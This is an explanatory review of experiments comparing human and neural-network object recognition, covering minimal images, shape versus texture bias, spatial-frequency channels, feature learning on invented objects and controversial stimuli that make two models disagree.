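Whole pictures contain redundant information, so Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest patches that people could still recognise. They began with ten greyscale pictures of different objects. For each picture or patch that people recognised, they made five reduced versions, by cropping it or lowering its resolution, and showed these to other people. They stopped when at least half of the viewers recognised a patch but fewer than half recognised each of its five reduced versions. They called such a patch a minimal recognisable configuration, or minimal image.

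About 14,000 people took part online and viewed 3,553 patches between them. Each person saw at most one patch from any picture, so they could not recognise a patch from having seen a larger one.

The share of people who recognised the object fell sharply, by an average of 0.57, between a minimal image and its least recognised reduced version, although the two patches looked nearly the same. The researchers chose the patches by their scores, which could exaggerate the drop. But each patch had about 40 viewers, so even if exactly half of all people could recognise a minimal image and each of its five reduced versions, selection would produce an apparent drop of only about 0.2. Most of the measured drop must therefore be real.

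A minimal image can suggest which features people use. If most people recognise a patch from a picture of an eagle, but few do once a thin strip containing the tip of the beak is removed, then the tip of the beak, or its position relative to the rest, is a good candidate for such a feature. Ullman and colleagues also point out that recognition dropped at the same patches for different people, which suggests that people use similar features despite having seen different things in their lives.

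They then tested five computer models on the same patches, including a deep CNN and HMAX, a model of the visual system. The models recognised minimal images less well than people did, and their drop in recognition was much smaller, 0.14 compared with 0.71 for people in this part of the study. The researchers concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models lacked.

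Funke and colleagues objected that the patches had been chosen by reducing images until people began to fail, and there was no reason for a network to fail at the same point. They repeated the search with BagNet-33, a CNN that can use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels. At each step they kept the reduced version that the network recognised best, and they stopped when its probability for the correct label fell below 0.5 on every version. The drop in probability at the last step averaged 0.99 on Ullman's pictures and was also large on a sample of ImageNet photographs. For a picture of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002.

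This refutes the claim that networks lack a sharp drop, but a real difference remains, because people and networks have different minimal patches. Funke and colleagues also reject the word "critical". People do badly on patches that are sufficient for a network, so the same reasoning would lead to the absurd conclusion that people lack features critical for recognition.

However, 0.99 and 0.71 are not directly comparable. The drop for people is the difference between the shares of viewers who recognised two patches, and viewers vary. The drop for BagNet-33 is the difference between two probabilities from one network, and networks often assign probabilities very close to 0 or 1. A drop near 1 shows that the network's answer changed abruptly, but it does not show that the network is more sensitive than people.

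A sharp drop may also mean something different in a network. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) tested every square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs, which would be impossible with people. They counted a region as fragile if moving it by one pixel, or making it two pixels narrower, changed the network's answer from right to wrong or the reverse. Among regions a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side, ResNet's answer changed on nearly 8% for at least one way of shrinking them, and on about 0.4% for every way.

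The two versions of a fragile region look almost identical, and people recognise them equally well. Fragile regions also occur at all sizes: almost one region in 50 was fragile for ResNet even when it covered most of the photograph, whereas people show the effect only when very little of the object is visible. If a network's answer changes with one row of pixels in a large, clear picture, that row is unlikely to contain a feature like the tip of a beak. Inferring the feature in use from the strip that disappeared is therefore much less reliable for networks than for people.

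Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the fragility comes from networks' known tendency to change their answer when an object shifts slightly within the frame. In a small CNN, they enlarged the areas over which a layer pools its responses, so that the position of a pattern mattered less. This made the network far more tolerant of shifted objects but barely reduced the number of fragile regions. They attribute the remaining fragility to the edges of the region, where each small move adds some patterns and removes others. Training on cropped images helped but did not bring the network to the human level.

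The location of the patches can still be informative. Some fragile regions lay entirely in the background, since a network can sometimes get the label right with no part of the object in view. That suggests it uses the surroundings as a feature. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* applied the search for minimal patches to CNNs to check other experiments, which had indicated that the features the CNNs needed were mostly local, covering at most 4–5% of the image.

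It is also unclear how people recognize a minimal image. Ullman and colleagues suspect that the brain first produces a rough list of candidate objects and then uses knowledge of each one to interpret the details, which their models did not do. Gruber, Ullman and Ahissar (2021), in *Oculo-retinal dynamics can explain the perception of minimal recognizable configurations*, offer another account, based on how eye movements across light and dark areas keep changing the retina's activity. Viewers in the 2016 experiment could look for as long as they liked, and later work by the same group found that recognition of minimal images can continue to develop for seconds. Networks do not process an image over time in this way, so part of the difference in recognition may come from how people and networks take in the patch, even if both use the same features.

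### Using the divergent images to study the brain

A list of divergent images can be useful even if nobody can name the property that sets them apart. Kar and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, used one to choose pictures to show monkeys while recording from their brains. They wanted to know whether quick recognition depends on recurrent processing, which includes feedback and signals that circulate within one area. They reasoned that pictures which primates recognise and a one-way network misses might be the ones that need recurrence.

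They tested 88 people, two monkeys and AlexNet on 1,320 pictures of ten objects, some of them partly hidden or with parts missing. The 266 pictures on which the monkeys' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's became "challenge" images, and the 149 on which the two scores were within 0.4 became "control" images. AlexNet did not fail completely on every challenge image. For example, a d′ gap of about 1.5 separates an observer with 93% hits and 7% false alarms from one with 77% hits and 23% false alarms.

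The researchers could see no property that distinguished the two sets. But people took 25 ms longer to respond to the challenge images, and monkeys 12 ms longer. The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. They trained a simple classifier on each 10 ms of activity to identify the object the monkey was looking at, and noted when the classifier became as accurate as the monkey. This happened after a median of 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images.

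A delay of 30 ms could have had a simpler cause, and Kar and colleagues checked several:

- The cells began responding to both sets at almost the same moment, with a difference of 0.17 ms, so the signal did not arrive late.
- The delay was still about 24 ms after the researchers equalised basic properties such as brightness and contrast across the two sets.
- It stayed at about 30 ms whether the objects were large or small, and whether the pictures were cluttered or plain.
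- It did not depend on the level of accuracy that the classifier had to reach. This matters because the researchers had selected challenge images partly for the monkeys' high scores, and a higher target takes longer to reach.

AlexNet's internal activity predicted about 44% of the explainable variation in the cells' early responses, but less than 20% later on, when the answers to many challenge images emerged. In another test, where a mask followed the picture, monkeys lost more accuracy on challenge images than on control images at short presentation times, but not at 267 ms.

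The size of the gap between the monkeys and AlexNet on an image also predicted how late the answer emerged in the brain (correlation 0.44). Object size, position and whether something covered the object were weaker predictors, even in combination. Kar and colleagues take this to mean that the network's failures reflect a mixture of properties that no single word such as "clutter" describes. The gap is therefore useful for choosing images, but it doesn't identify a feature that an experimenter could alter.

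The evidence for recurrence is indirect because Kar and colleagues measured a delay without switching off any circuit. They found that deeper one-way networks, such as ResNet-50, had fewer challenge images and predicted the late responses better than AlexNet did. They suggest that the extra layers perform some of the computation that the brain performs by reusing the same cells. If so, part of the original divergence came from AlexNet having only eight layers.

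Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tested whether recurrence makes a network's behaviour more human. They showed 218 people images of objects that were partly covered, cut away, scrambled or placed on cluttered backgrounds, changes that earlier research had linked to recurrence. They gave the same task to fifteen networks, some recurrent and some not. Larger networks did better and matched people more closely in which changes were hardest, whether or not they were recurrent. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones matched people's confusions between categories less well.

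This weakens the inference that a network needs recurrence because it fails on certain images. It does not contradict the recordings, because the brain may use recurrence in ways that these networks do not imitate. Klein and colleagues' experiment with brief, masked images also casts doubt on the inference, though unlike Kar and colleagues, they did not choose images because a particular network failed on them.

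### Wording the guess

A testable guess about features names a property that the experimenter can change and predicts how each system's answers will change with it. For example, the experimenter might predict that removing the surface pattern while keeping the outline will reduce the network's accuracy more than people's. Altering new pictures in this way could show that the prediction is wrong, whereas the claim that "the network relies on texture" is too vague to predict much.

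A guess about features is most likely to be wrong when it is based on how people would do the task. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell drawings that contained a closed outline from drawings in which the line stayed open, with a few stray lines as distractions. People, who are believed to do this by following the line as a whole, got 88% right. The network got 99.95% right, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, so its high score did not show that it had learned what a closed outline is.

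They then trained a BagNet, which cannot follow a line across the picture, on the same drawings, and it still got close to 90% right. The stray lines in these drawings were all too long to fit inside one of its small patches, so a short line with a loose end indicated an open outline. The ResNet-50 was probably relying mainly on some other feature, which the researchers did not identify. When they tested both networks on drawings with shorter stray lines, the BagNet failed and the ResNet-50 did well.

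## Testing the guess by altering the images

Take the guess that a network relies on surface texture and a person on outline. To test it, the experimenter makes two altered versions of each photograph, one without the surface pattern and one with the outline broken up. Everything else stays fixed, and the experimenter predicts roughly these accuracies beforehand:

| | Untouched | Surface pattern removed | Outline broken up |
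|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 90% | 55% |
| Network | 95% | 55% | 90% |

The second alteration is needed because networks often fail on pictures unlike those in their training set. If the experimenter removed only the surface pattern, the network's fall to 55% might mean only that the picture was unfamiliar. But breaking up the outline also makes the picture unfamiliar, and there the network is predicted to beat the person. The photographs should also be new, to avoid the selection by luck described earlier.

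In practice, no alteration changes only one feature. Smoothing away a cat's fur, for example, also softens the edges of its ears. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this, and two of them have led to opposite conclusions about the field's best-known guess, that CNNs rely on texture.

### Setting shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first removed texture from the images. People recognised black silhouettes much better than four CNNs did, and the gap was even larger for edge drawings. The networks could have failed because these images were unfamiliar, so the researchers turned to the cue-conflict images mentioned earlier, which look more natural.

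They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. For animals, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, it was often a crowd of the same object, such as many bottles side by side. The researchers replaced any picture that one of the four CNNs misclassified. Otherwise, a network might have classified a cat with elephant skin as a cat only because it could not recognise elephant skin.

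They combined the pictures by style transfer, which uses a trained CNN to redraw one picture with the surface appearance of another. A program adjusts an image's pixels step by step until the CNN's responses to it meet two conditions. The CNN's filters must respond in roughly the same places as they do to the first picture, which preserves the layout. Pairs of filters must also respond together about as often as they do to the second picture, wherever in the image this happens, which reproduces the texture.

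The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. When measuring bias, they left out the 80 images whose shape and texture categories were the same. Ten people saw each image for 200 ms, followed by a mask, and clicked one of 16 icons. The researchers did not mention shape or texture in the instructions, and told participants there was no right or wrong answer.

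The researchers then calculated each observer's shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network gives the shape category for 200 of the 1,200 images, the texture category for 600 and some other category for 400. Its shape bias is 200 / 800, or 25%, because the calculation excludes the 400 other answers.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The researchers then repeated the experiment with different instructions. Ten new participants, told to ignore texture, answered almost exactly as the first group had. Another ten, told to ignore shape and click on the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias. People's preference for shape is therefore not just a result of how they understood the task.

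In the third control, the researchers cut textures to the outline of an object and placed them on a white background. The 32 participants again favoured shape, but the CNNs' texture bias was weaker than before. Geirhos and colleagues consider these images harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less clearly. The weaker bias may also mean that some of the original effect came from style transfer, which spreads the texture over the background as well.

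### Training a network to use shape

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether the texture bias came from the training images. They made a copy of ImageNet, called Stylized-ImageNet, in which each photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting. The painting's texture was unrelated to the label, so a network trained on these images had to use features other than texture.

A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When it was trained and tested on the stylised pictures, that figure fell to 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained and tested on the stylised pictures reached 79.0%, so they still contained enough information about larger structures for a network to classify them.

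Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. It also made the network more accurate than the standard version on every distortion tested, such as noise and low contrast, except blur, although its training had included none of them. This supports the idea that people cope with distortion partly because they use shape. The change in shape bias is also strong evidence that the texture bias is not built into the architecture, because the same design learned to rely on texture or shape depending on its training images.

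Stylised training could have helped simply by making the test images more familiar. Geirhos and colleagues made this less likely by using different style-transfer methods for training and testing, but both kinds of image still combine an object's layout with a texture from another image.

### Shape bias and error consistency

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues compared the shape bias of networks trained on different amounts of stylised data with their error consistency with people on the cue-conflict images:

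| Network's shape bias | κ with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

They conclude that networks which rely on shape make more human-like errors. The trend is clear, but it comes from only four networks, two of which are almost the same. Even the highest κ is well below the 0.331 between two people.

How answers were scored may also explain part of the rise. Because only shape answers count as right, the ten people were right on 77.5% of the images on average and the standard ResNet-50 on 18%. κ between observers with those accuracies cannot exceed about 0.12, so ResNet-50's 0.068 is more than half the maximum.

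The published table does not give the accuracy of the network with a shape bias of 81.4%. If it were right on half of the images, its κ with the average person could be as high as 0.45, more than twice its actual value of 0.195. Giving more shape answers would thus also raise the limit on κ. The correlation therefore shows that changing the feature a network follows brings its pattern of right and wrong answers closer to people's on these images, but not that the same shapes are hard for the network and for people.

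A better test would compare the same networks with people on noisy or low-contrast photographs, where the scoring rule favours neither feature. If κ rose there too, the scoring rule could not be the explanation.

### Problems with the cue-conflict images

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) questioned whether cue-conflict images really set shape against texture. They compared how well networks recognised each category from the shape or texture in these images with how well they recognised it from silhouettes and edge drawings. Recognition from the shape cue was related mainly to recognition from edge drawings and hardly to recognition from silhouettes, so the images seem to preserve local contours better than overall form. Recognition from the texture cue was also related to recognition from the shape-only pictures, which suggests that the textures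 contained some shape information.

The two cues are also not equally clear. In one image, elephant skin makes a keyboard's shape unrecognisable, but texture seems to be the less clear cue overall. Kim and colleagues had 88 people identify the shape or the texture in single images and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for more than two raters. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People's 95.9% shape bias may therefore be partly due to textures they could not identify. In the original study, people recognised almost all of the textures when these were shown alone, so the problem probably arises when the two pictures are combined.

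Another objection is that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network uses either cue. A network that follows shape on 8% of images and texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, as does one that follows shape on 80% and texture on 20%. The ratio can also rise because a network has become worse at using texture. Kim and colleagues saw this kind of change when they stored the parameters of ResNets with fewer and fewer digits, which gradually damages a network. Shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. On their own images, the networks got worse at recognizing objects from both shape and texture.

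Kim and colleagues also object to restricting a network's answers to the 16 categories. If its first choice is "rabbit", which is not one of them, and its second is "cat", the experimenter records "cat". This is less of a problem when comparing the network with people, who had to choose from the same 16.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each picture provides only one type of cue. The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking of 1,000 labels:

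sensitivity = average of 1 / rank

If the correct label comes first, second and fourth for three pictures, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58. Researchers calculate it separately for shape and texture, so a network can score well on both. The texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores. For an ordinary ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images, so most of the network's apparent preference for texture disappeared.

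The new test shows that a network can recognise a clock from its shape and a strawberry from its texture, but not which cue it would use when both are available. Kim and colleagues judged the test partly by whether it gave higher shape scores to networks whose training they expected to encourage the use of shape, so the test is less suitable for checking those expectations.

### Removing one feature at a time

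Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, altered photographs to weaken one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of using images with conflicting cues. They objected that the textures in the cue-conflict experiment contained pieces of shape and covered the background as well as the object. They also objected that participants answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which could have led them to favour shape.

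They used 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. They made four altered versions of each:

- Global shape: they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- Local shape: they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels.
- Texture: they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations in brightness and colour but largely spares strong edges.
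- Colour: they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version, for 200 ms, followed by a mask. They chose from a list of category names instead of icons and could also click "not clear". The result is a relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals:

| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
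|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the 6 by 6 shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. They also found that training has a large effect, since the same architecture kept 62% after a modern training procedure. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

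The alterations were not equally strong, which weakens the comparison between shape and texture. Burgert and colleagues checked them by measuring fine variation for texture and edges for shape. The bilateral filter left about 52% of the original texture measure and 80% of the shape measure. The 6 by 6 shuffle left all of the texture measure but only 18% of the shape measure. A network that relied equally on both features would therefore probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Gaussian blur reduced the texture measure further, to 35%, but also reduced the shape measure to 66%.

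Shuffling also creates straight edges where unrelated pieces meet, which ordinary photographs don't contain. Burgert and colleagues admit that such artefacts may affect a network whatever features it uses. They add that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, for example by masking out blocks, so the better-trained networks may cope better with shuffled images simply because they were trained on similar ones.

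The table also doesn't settle how the network differs from people. When local shape was weakened, the basic ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy and people lost 24%, a gap of 48 points. When texture was weakened, the network lost about 20% and people lost 2%, a gap of 18 points. The gap is larger for local shape, but the ratio is larger for texture, at about ten to one compared with about three to one. People's accuracy barely changed when texture was weakened, so even a small loss for the network produces a large ratio.

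The scoring rule had less influence. Burgert and colleagues accepted a network's answer only if the combined probability of the category was above 0.5. When they used the most probable category instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% under the local-shape alteration and 84% under the texture alteration, so the order of the results did not change.

They repeated the procedure with ResNet-50s trained on other kinds of images. Networks for satellite and aerial images lost much more accuracy when the texture was weakened, and several of those for medical images depended heavily on colour. This makes sense because a field has no distinctive outline from above and the colour of a stained cell can be a diagnostic sign. A sound conclusion about CNNs may therefore hold only for those trained on photographs of objects.

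### Why conflict and removal can give different verdicts

A conflict image, in which two features point to different answers, shows which one determines the system's response, while removing a feature shows whether the system can still recognize the image without it.

Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category and recognises an object if its total is at least 1. The object's texture contributes 3 and its shape contributes 2. In a cue-conflict image, the texture category gets 3 and the shape category gets 2, so the network always follows texture and its shape bias is 0%. If the experimenter instead removes texture from an ordinary photograph, the remaining 2 from shape is enough for recognition, and if the experimenter removes shape, the remaining 3 from texture is also enough. The network therefore has a complete texture bias on the cue-conflict test, even though it can recognise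 objects in ordinary photographs from either feature alone.

If the network needed a total of 2.5, it would fail without texture but not without shape, and the conflict result would be the same as before. A network that prefers texture therefore may or may not need it.

The two studies also use the words differently. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same across a region, and they accept that such a pattern can contain small shapes, giving the example of a crowd of bottles. Burgert and colleagues count part-level contours as local shape. A network that recognises the neck of a bottle could therefore show a texture bias in the first experiment and rely on local shape in the second.

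Both experiments suggest that the standard CNNs relied more than people did on information within small regions. That information could be called texture or local shape, depending on its scale and whether the pattern repeats. The claim that CNNs use texture in the everyday sense, such as the feel of fur or bark, is less well supported than the original title suggests.

### Adding noise to one band of detail

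Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern alternates between light and dark across an image. It can be measured on a scale, so testing it depends less on definitions. Low frequencies carry coarse forms and high frequencies carry fine detail. Researchers measure ranges of frequency in octaves, where one octave is a doubling of frequency.

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) adapts critical-band masking, a method from hearing research. The experimenter adds noise limited to a narrow band of frequencies and measures how much an observer can tolerate while still recognising the object. The less noise the observer can tolerate in a band, the more they probably rely on it.

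The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to greyscale and reduced them to 20% of their contrast, which left room to add noise without exceeding the range from black to white.
2. They added noise in one of seven bands, each an octave wide, centred on 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. There were four strengths of noise in each band, and some pictures had none, which made 29 conditions.
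3. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. For each band, the researchers estimated the strength of noise at which accuracy fell to 50%.
4. They fitted a bell curve to the sensitivities across the seven bands. The width of the curve at half its height is the width of the observer's "channel", the range of frequencies that the observer uses.

If σ is the standard deviation of the curve in octaves, then

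width = 2σ√(ln 4)

People's channel was about one octave wide (σ = 0.42) and typically peaked at 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier studies had found a channel about as narrow for letters and simple striped patterns.

The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves wide for a vision transformer to 5.98 octaves for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which trains a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. The highest frequency in the human channel is twice the lowest, compared with about five times for the vision transformer and 63 times for the ResNet-50. Noise in very coarse or very fine detail therefore disrupts networks but barely affects people. This agrees with the blur experiment by Klein and colleagues, in which removing fine detail hurt networks more than people.

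Networks with narrower channels also followed shape more often, and channel width accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias across the networks. Channel width, peak position and overall sensitivity to noise together accounted for 51%. These are correlations between existing networks, and Subramanian and colleagues did not test whether narrowing a network's channel would raise its shape bias.

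Sensitivity to noise in a band is not quite the same as reliance on that band. A network might fail because its training included no such noise, even if it normally makes little use of the band. People might switch to a clean band when their usual one becomes noisy, which would make the usual one look less important. Subramanian and colleagues mention that adding noise to a band and filtering the band out give different results in people. Comparing the two methods would show whether the wide channels reflect the networks' features or their vulnerability to noise.

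The one-octave estimate is also fairly rough. The test bands were themselves one octave wide, and each condition had only a few dozen pictures. Participants worked online with no time limit, so the size of the image on the retina and the viewing time were not strictly controlled. These problems make small differences in width less reliable, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between people and networks, since even the narrowest network channel was more than twice as wide as the human one.

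### Teaching people and networks new categories

The experiments so far use familiar objects, so the experimenter cannot control what people learned about them in childhood or what a network learned from millions of photographs. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) instead invented objects and chose which features would predict their categories.

Each object consisted of 30 to 55 coloured patches arranged in five straight segments. Each of the five categories had its own arrangement of segments, which the researchers called its shape. A second feature also identified the category. Depending on the experiment, this was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object. The other properties varied at random.

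In each experiment, 25 people learned the categories from 300 training pictures, with feedback after every answer. A ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet trained on 2,000 pictures. The researchers then used four kinds of test picture to find out what the learners had picked up:

| What the learner uses | Both features present | Features in conflict | Shape only | Second feature only |
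|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | High | High | High | Low |
| Second feature | High | Low | Low | High |
| Both | High | Medium | High | High |
| Neither | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The entries are accuracies. In the first three columns, an answer was right if it matched the shape, and in the last column, if it matched the second feature. Because the experiment included both conflict and removal, the researchers could distinguish a learner who preferred shape but had also learned the second feature from one who had learned only shape.

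When shape and a second feature both predicted the category perfectly, people learned shape and ignored the second feature, whether it was patch position, segment colour or patch size. On pictures with only the second feature, their accuracy was between 20% and 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The network did much better than people on these pictures. In most cases it had also learned something about shape, but it followed the second feature when the two conflicted.

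The researchers then made shape a less reliable guide by including it in only 80% of the training pictures, while the second feature was in all of them. The network now relied almost entirely on the second feature, but people still relied on shape. Neither behaved like a statistical model that used all the evidence it received, which learned both features.

Colouring the whole object gave a different result. When shape and colour were equally good features, 12 participants relied mostly on shape and 13 on colour. When shape became less reliable, 7 relied mostly on shape and 18 on colour. Almost every participant had picked one feature, although the average accuracy looked as if people used both.

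Malhotra and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the images that had raised the shape bias in the earlier experiment. It used shape more than the ordinary network did, but switched to the second feature once that feature became more predictive, even when only the last of its 50 layers could learn. A network can therefore have a high shape bias on familiar objects without sharing people's tendency to look for shape in new ones.

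A preference for shape did not fully explain people's difficulty. In a further experiment, the segments had no consistent arrangement, so participants could use only the second feature. Their accuracy was 98.67% when that feature was the colour of the whole object, 52.40% for patch size, 21.47% for segment colour and 17.47% for patch position. The network learned all four. People still failed on segment colour and patch position when the researchers told them which feature to use, showed them examples and gave them three seconds per picture instead of one.

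A pilot study showed that people could see these features, despite the term "feature blindness". After looking at a marked patch, participants clicked on the same position in a second picture with a typical error of a quarter of a patch width. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that the difficulty lies in memory. To learn the rule about segment colours, a person has to remember five colours from each picture and compare them with those in earlier pictures of the same category.

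The network had more opportunity to learn than the people did, since it could go through its 2,000 pictures repeatedly until it stopped improving. The researchers accept that people might switch to a more predictive feature after much more training. The experiment also tested how people learn new categories, so someone who ignores the colour of a segment in these objects might still use a small coloured mark to identify a familiar bird. The results are better evidence of which features people are inclined to learn than of which ones they use for every object they know.

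### Rearranging the parts of an object

A system can follow shape in a cue-conflict image by recognising one local contour, such as a cat's ear, without using the overall form. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, designed pictures for which this should not be enough. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually turning random noise into a picture, to make pairs of images from the same pieces. The pieces look like one object in one arrangement and a different object in the other.

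A network that only registers which pieces are present would give the same answer to both pictures, so it could get at most one right. A network therefore earns credit on the Configural Shape Score only when it recognises both. These pairs keep the local content but change the layout, which cue-conflict images preserve while changing the texture.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. Neither accuracy on ImageNet nor shape bias fully explained a network's score, but networks with higher scores also did better on other tests that depend on shape. This supports treating sensitivity to the arrangement of parts as a separate feature. A network that labels a cue-conflict image "cat" rather than "elephant" may still be largely insensitive to how the parts of a cat fit together.

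The score is limited by what the image generator can produce. The generator may be able to build only certain pairs of objects from the same pieces, and the results may not hold for other pairs. The images also test how a system responds to the arrangement of a whole object, not how it combines separate parts, which Doshi and colleagues regard as a different ability.

Kim and colleagues mention two related approaches. Tartaglini and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture, which keeps the outline but loses contours inside the object. Wen and colleagues gradually degraded an object's global shape and measured how performance changed. Both approaches test overall form more clearly than style transfer does, though a system may also fail because the pictures look unnatural.

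### What each design can confuse

| Design | What changes | What stays fixed | What it can confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (Geirhos and colleagues) | Which category the texture suggests | The object's layout, approximately | A preference for one feature with the greater clarity of that feature, or with an inability to recognise the other |
| Removal (Burgert and colleagues) | The strength of shape, texture or colour | The other features, approximately | Reliance on a feature with the strength of the alteration or the unfamiliarity of the result |
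| Noise in one band (Subramanian and colleagues) | The frequency and strength of the noise | The photograph beneath the noise | Use of a band with general sensitivity to noise |
| Teaching (Malhotra and colleagues) | Which features predict a new category | The kind of object and the random variation in its other properties | The features an observer uses with the features it can learn in the time allowed |
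| Rearrangement (Doshi and colleagues) | The layout of the pieces | The pieces themselves | Sensitivity to layout with the ability to recognise generated pictures |

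## Building images on which the systems must disagree

Every alteration described so far tests a feature that the experimenter already suspects. Another approach starts with two networks that might each be a good model of human vision. The experimenter generates an image to which the networks confidently give different labels, then finds out which label people choose. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) developed this method in *Controversial stimuli*, the name they gave to such images.

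### Why ordinary images rarely separate two networks

If two networks each label 98% of 1,000 photographs correctly, they make 20 errors each, so there are at most 40 images that one network labels correctly and the other does not. They give the same label to nearly all the rest, so people's answers on those images cannot show which network is the better model.

A more accurate network is not necessarily more human-like. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces cameras leave in a picture, since owners often photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. This network could be more accurate than one that uses the animals' appearance, as people do. Noisy images and silhouettes expose more differences, but experimenters choose them without knowing where two particular networks disagree, and both networks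 may fail in the same way.

*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared how well six VGG-16 networks, each trained on a different task or dataset, predicted people's judgements of how different two faces look. No network was clearly best on random pairs of faces or on pairs chosen to cover the range of differences, although people's judgements of the second set were highly reliable. On pairs chosen to make the networks disagree, the network that had learned to recover the settings of the computer model that generated each face predicted people's judgements significantly better than the other five.

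### The controversiality score

To search for a dividing image, the experimenter needs a number that is high only when two networks confidently disagree. For networks A and B, categories a and b, and an image x, Golan and colleagues define it as

c(x) = min { p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

Here p_A(a) is the probability, according to network A, that the image contains category a. The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only if A detects a but not b, and B detects b but not a.

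Suppose A gives an image a probability of 0.95 of containing a 7 and 0.10 of containing a 3, while B gives 0.85 for a 3 and 0.20 for a 7. The score is the smallest of 0.95, 1 − 0.10, 0.85 and 1 − 0.20, which is 0.80. If A instead gave 0.60 for the 3, the score would fall to 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, because A would no longer give B's answer a low probability.

A simpler score, the smaller of p_A(a) and p_B(b), is enough for networks whose probabilities must add up to 1. Golan and colleagues had each network score every category separately, because a person can see two digits in one image or none. They also rescaled the networks' probabilities, since networks tend to be overconfident.

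The synthesis then works as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, and change the pixels in the direction that raises it.
3. Repeat until the score stops rising. One published example took 373 steps.
4. Keep the image if its score is at least 0.75.

The search can fail. If both networks assign exactly the same images to the two categories, no controversial image exists.

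In principle, the best image is the one for which people's answers are expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is right. Golan and colleagues thought finding such images was too difficult for large networks without strong assumptions, so they used the score as a shortcut. A review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte, announced in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), connects controversial images with this statistical approach.

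### Digits and small photographs

Golan and colleagues first tested nine models of digit recognition, all trained on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Six were discriminative, meaning they learned only to map images to labels. These included ordinary CNNs, networks with feedback and networks with adversarial training. Two were generative, meaning they learned what images of each digit look like and classified a new image as the digit under which it was most likely. The better of these two, called ABS (analysis by synthesis), has a separate neural network for each digit. The ninth model classified an image based on how well it could reconstruct the image.

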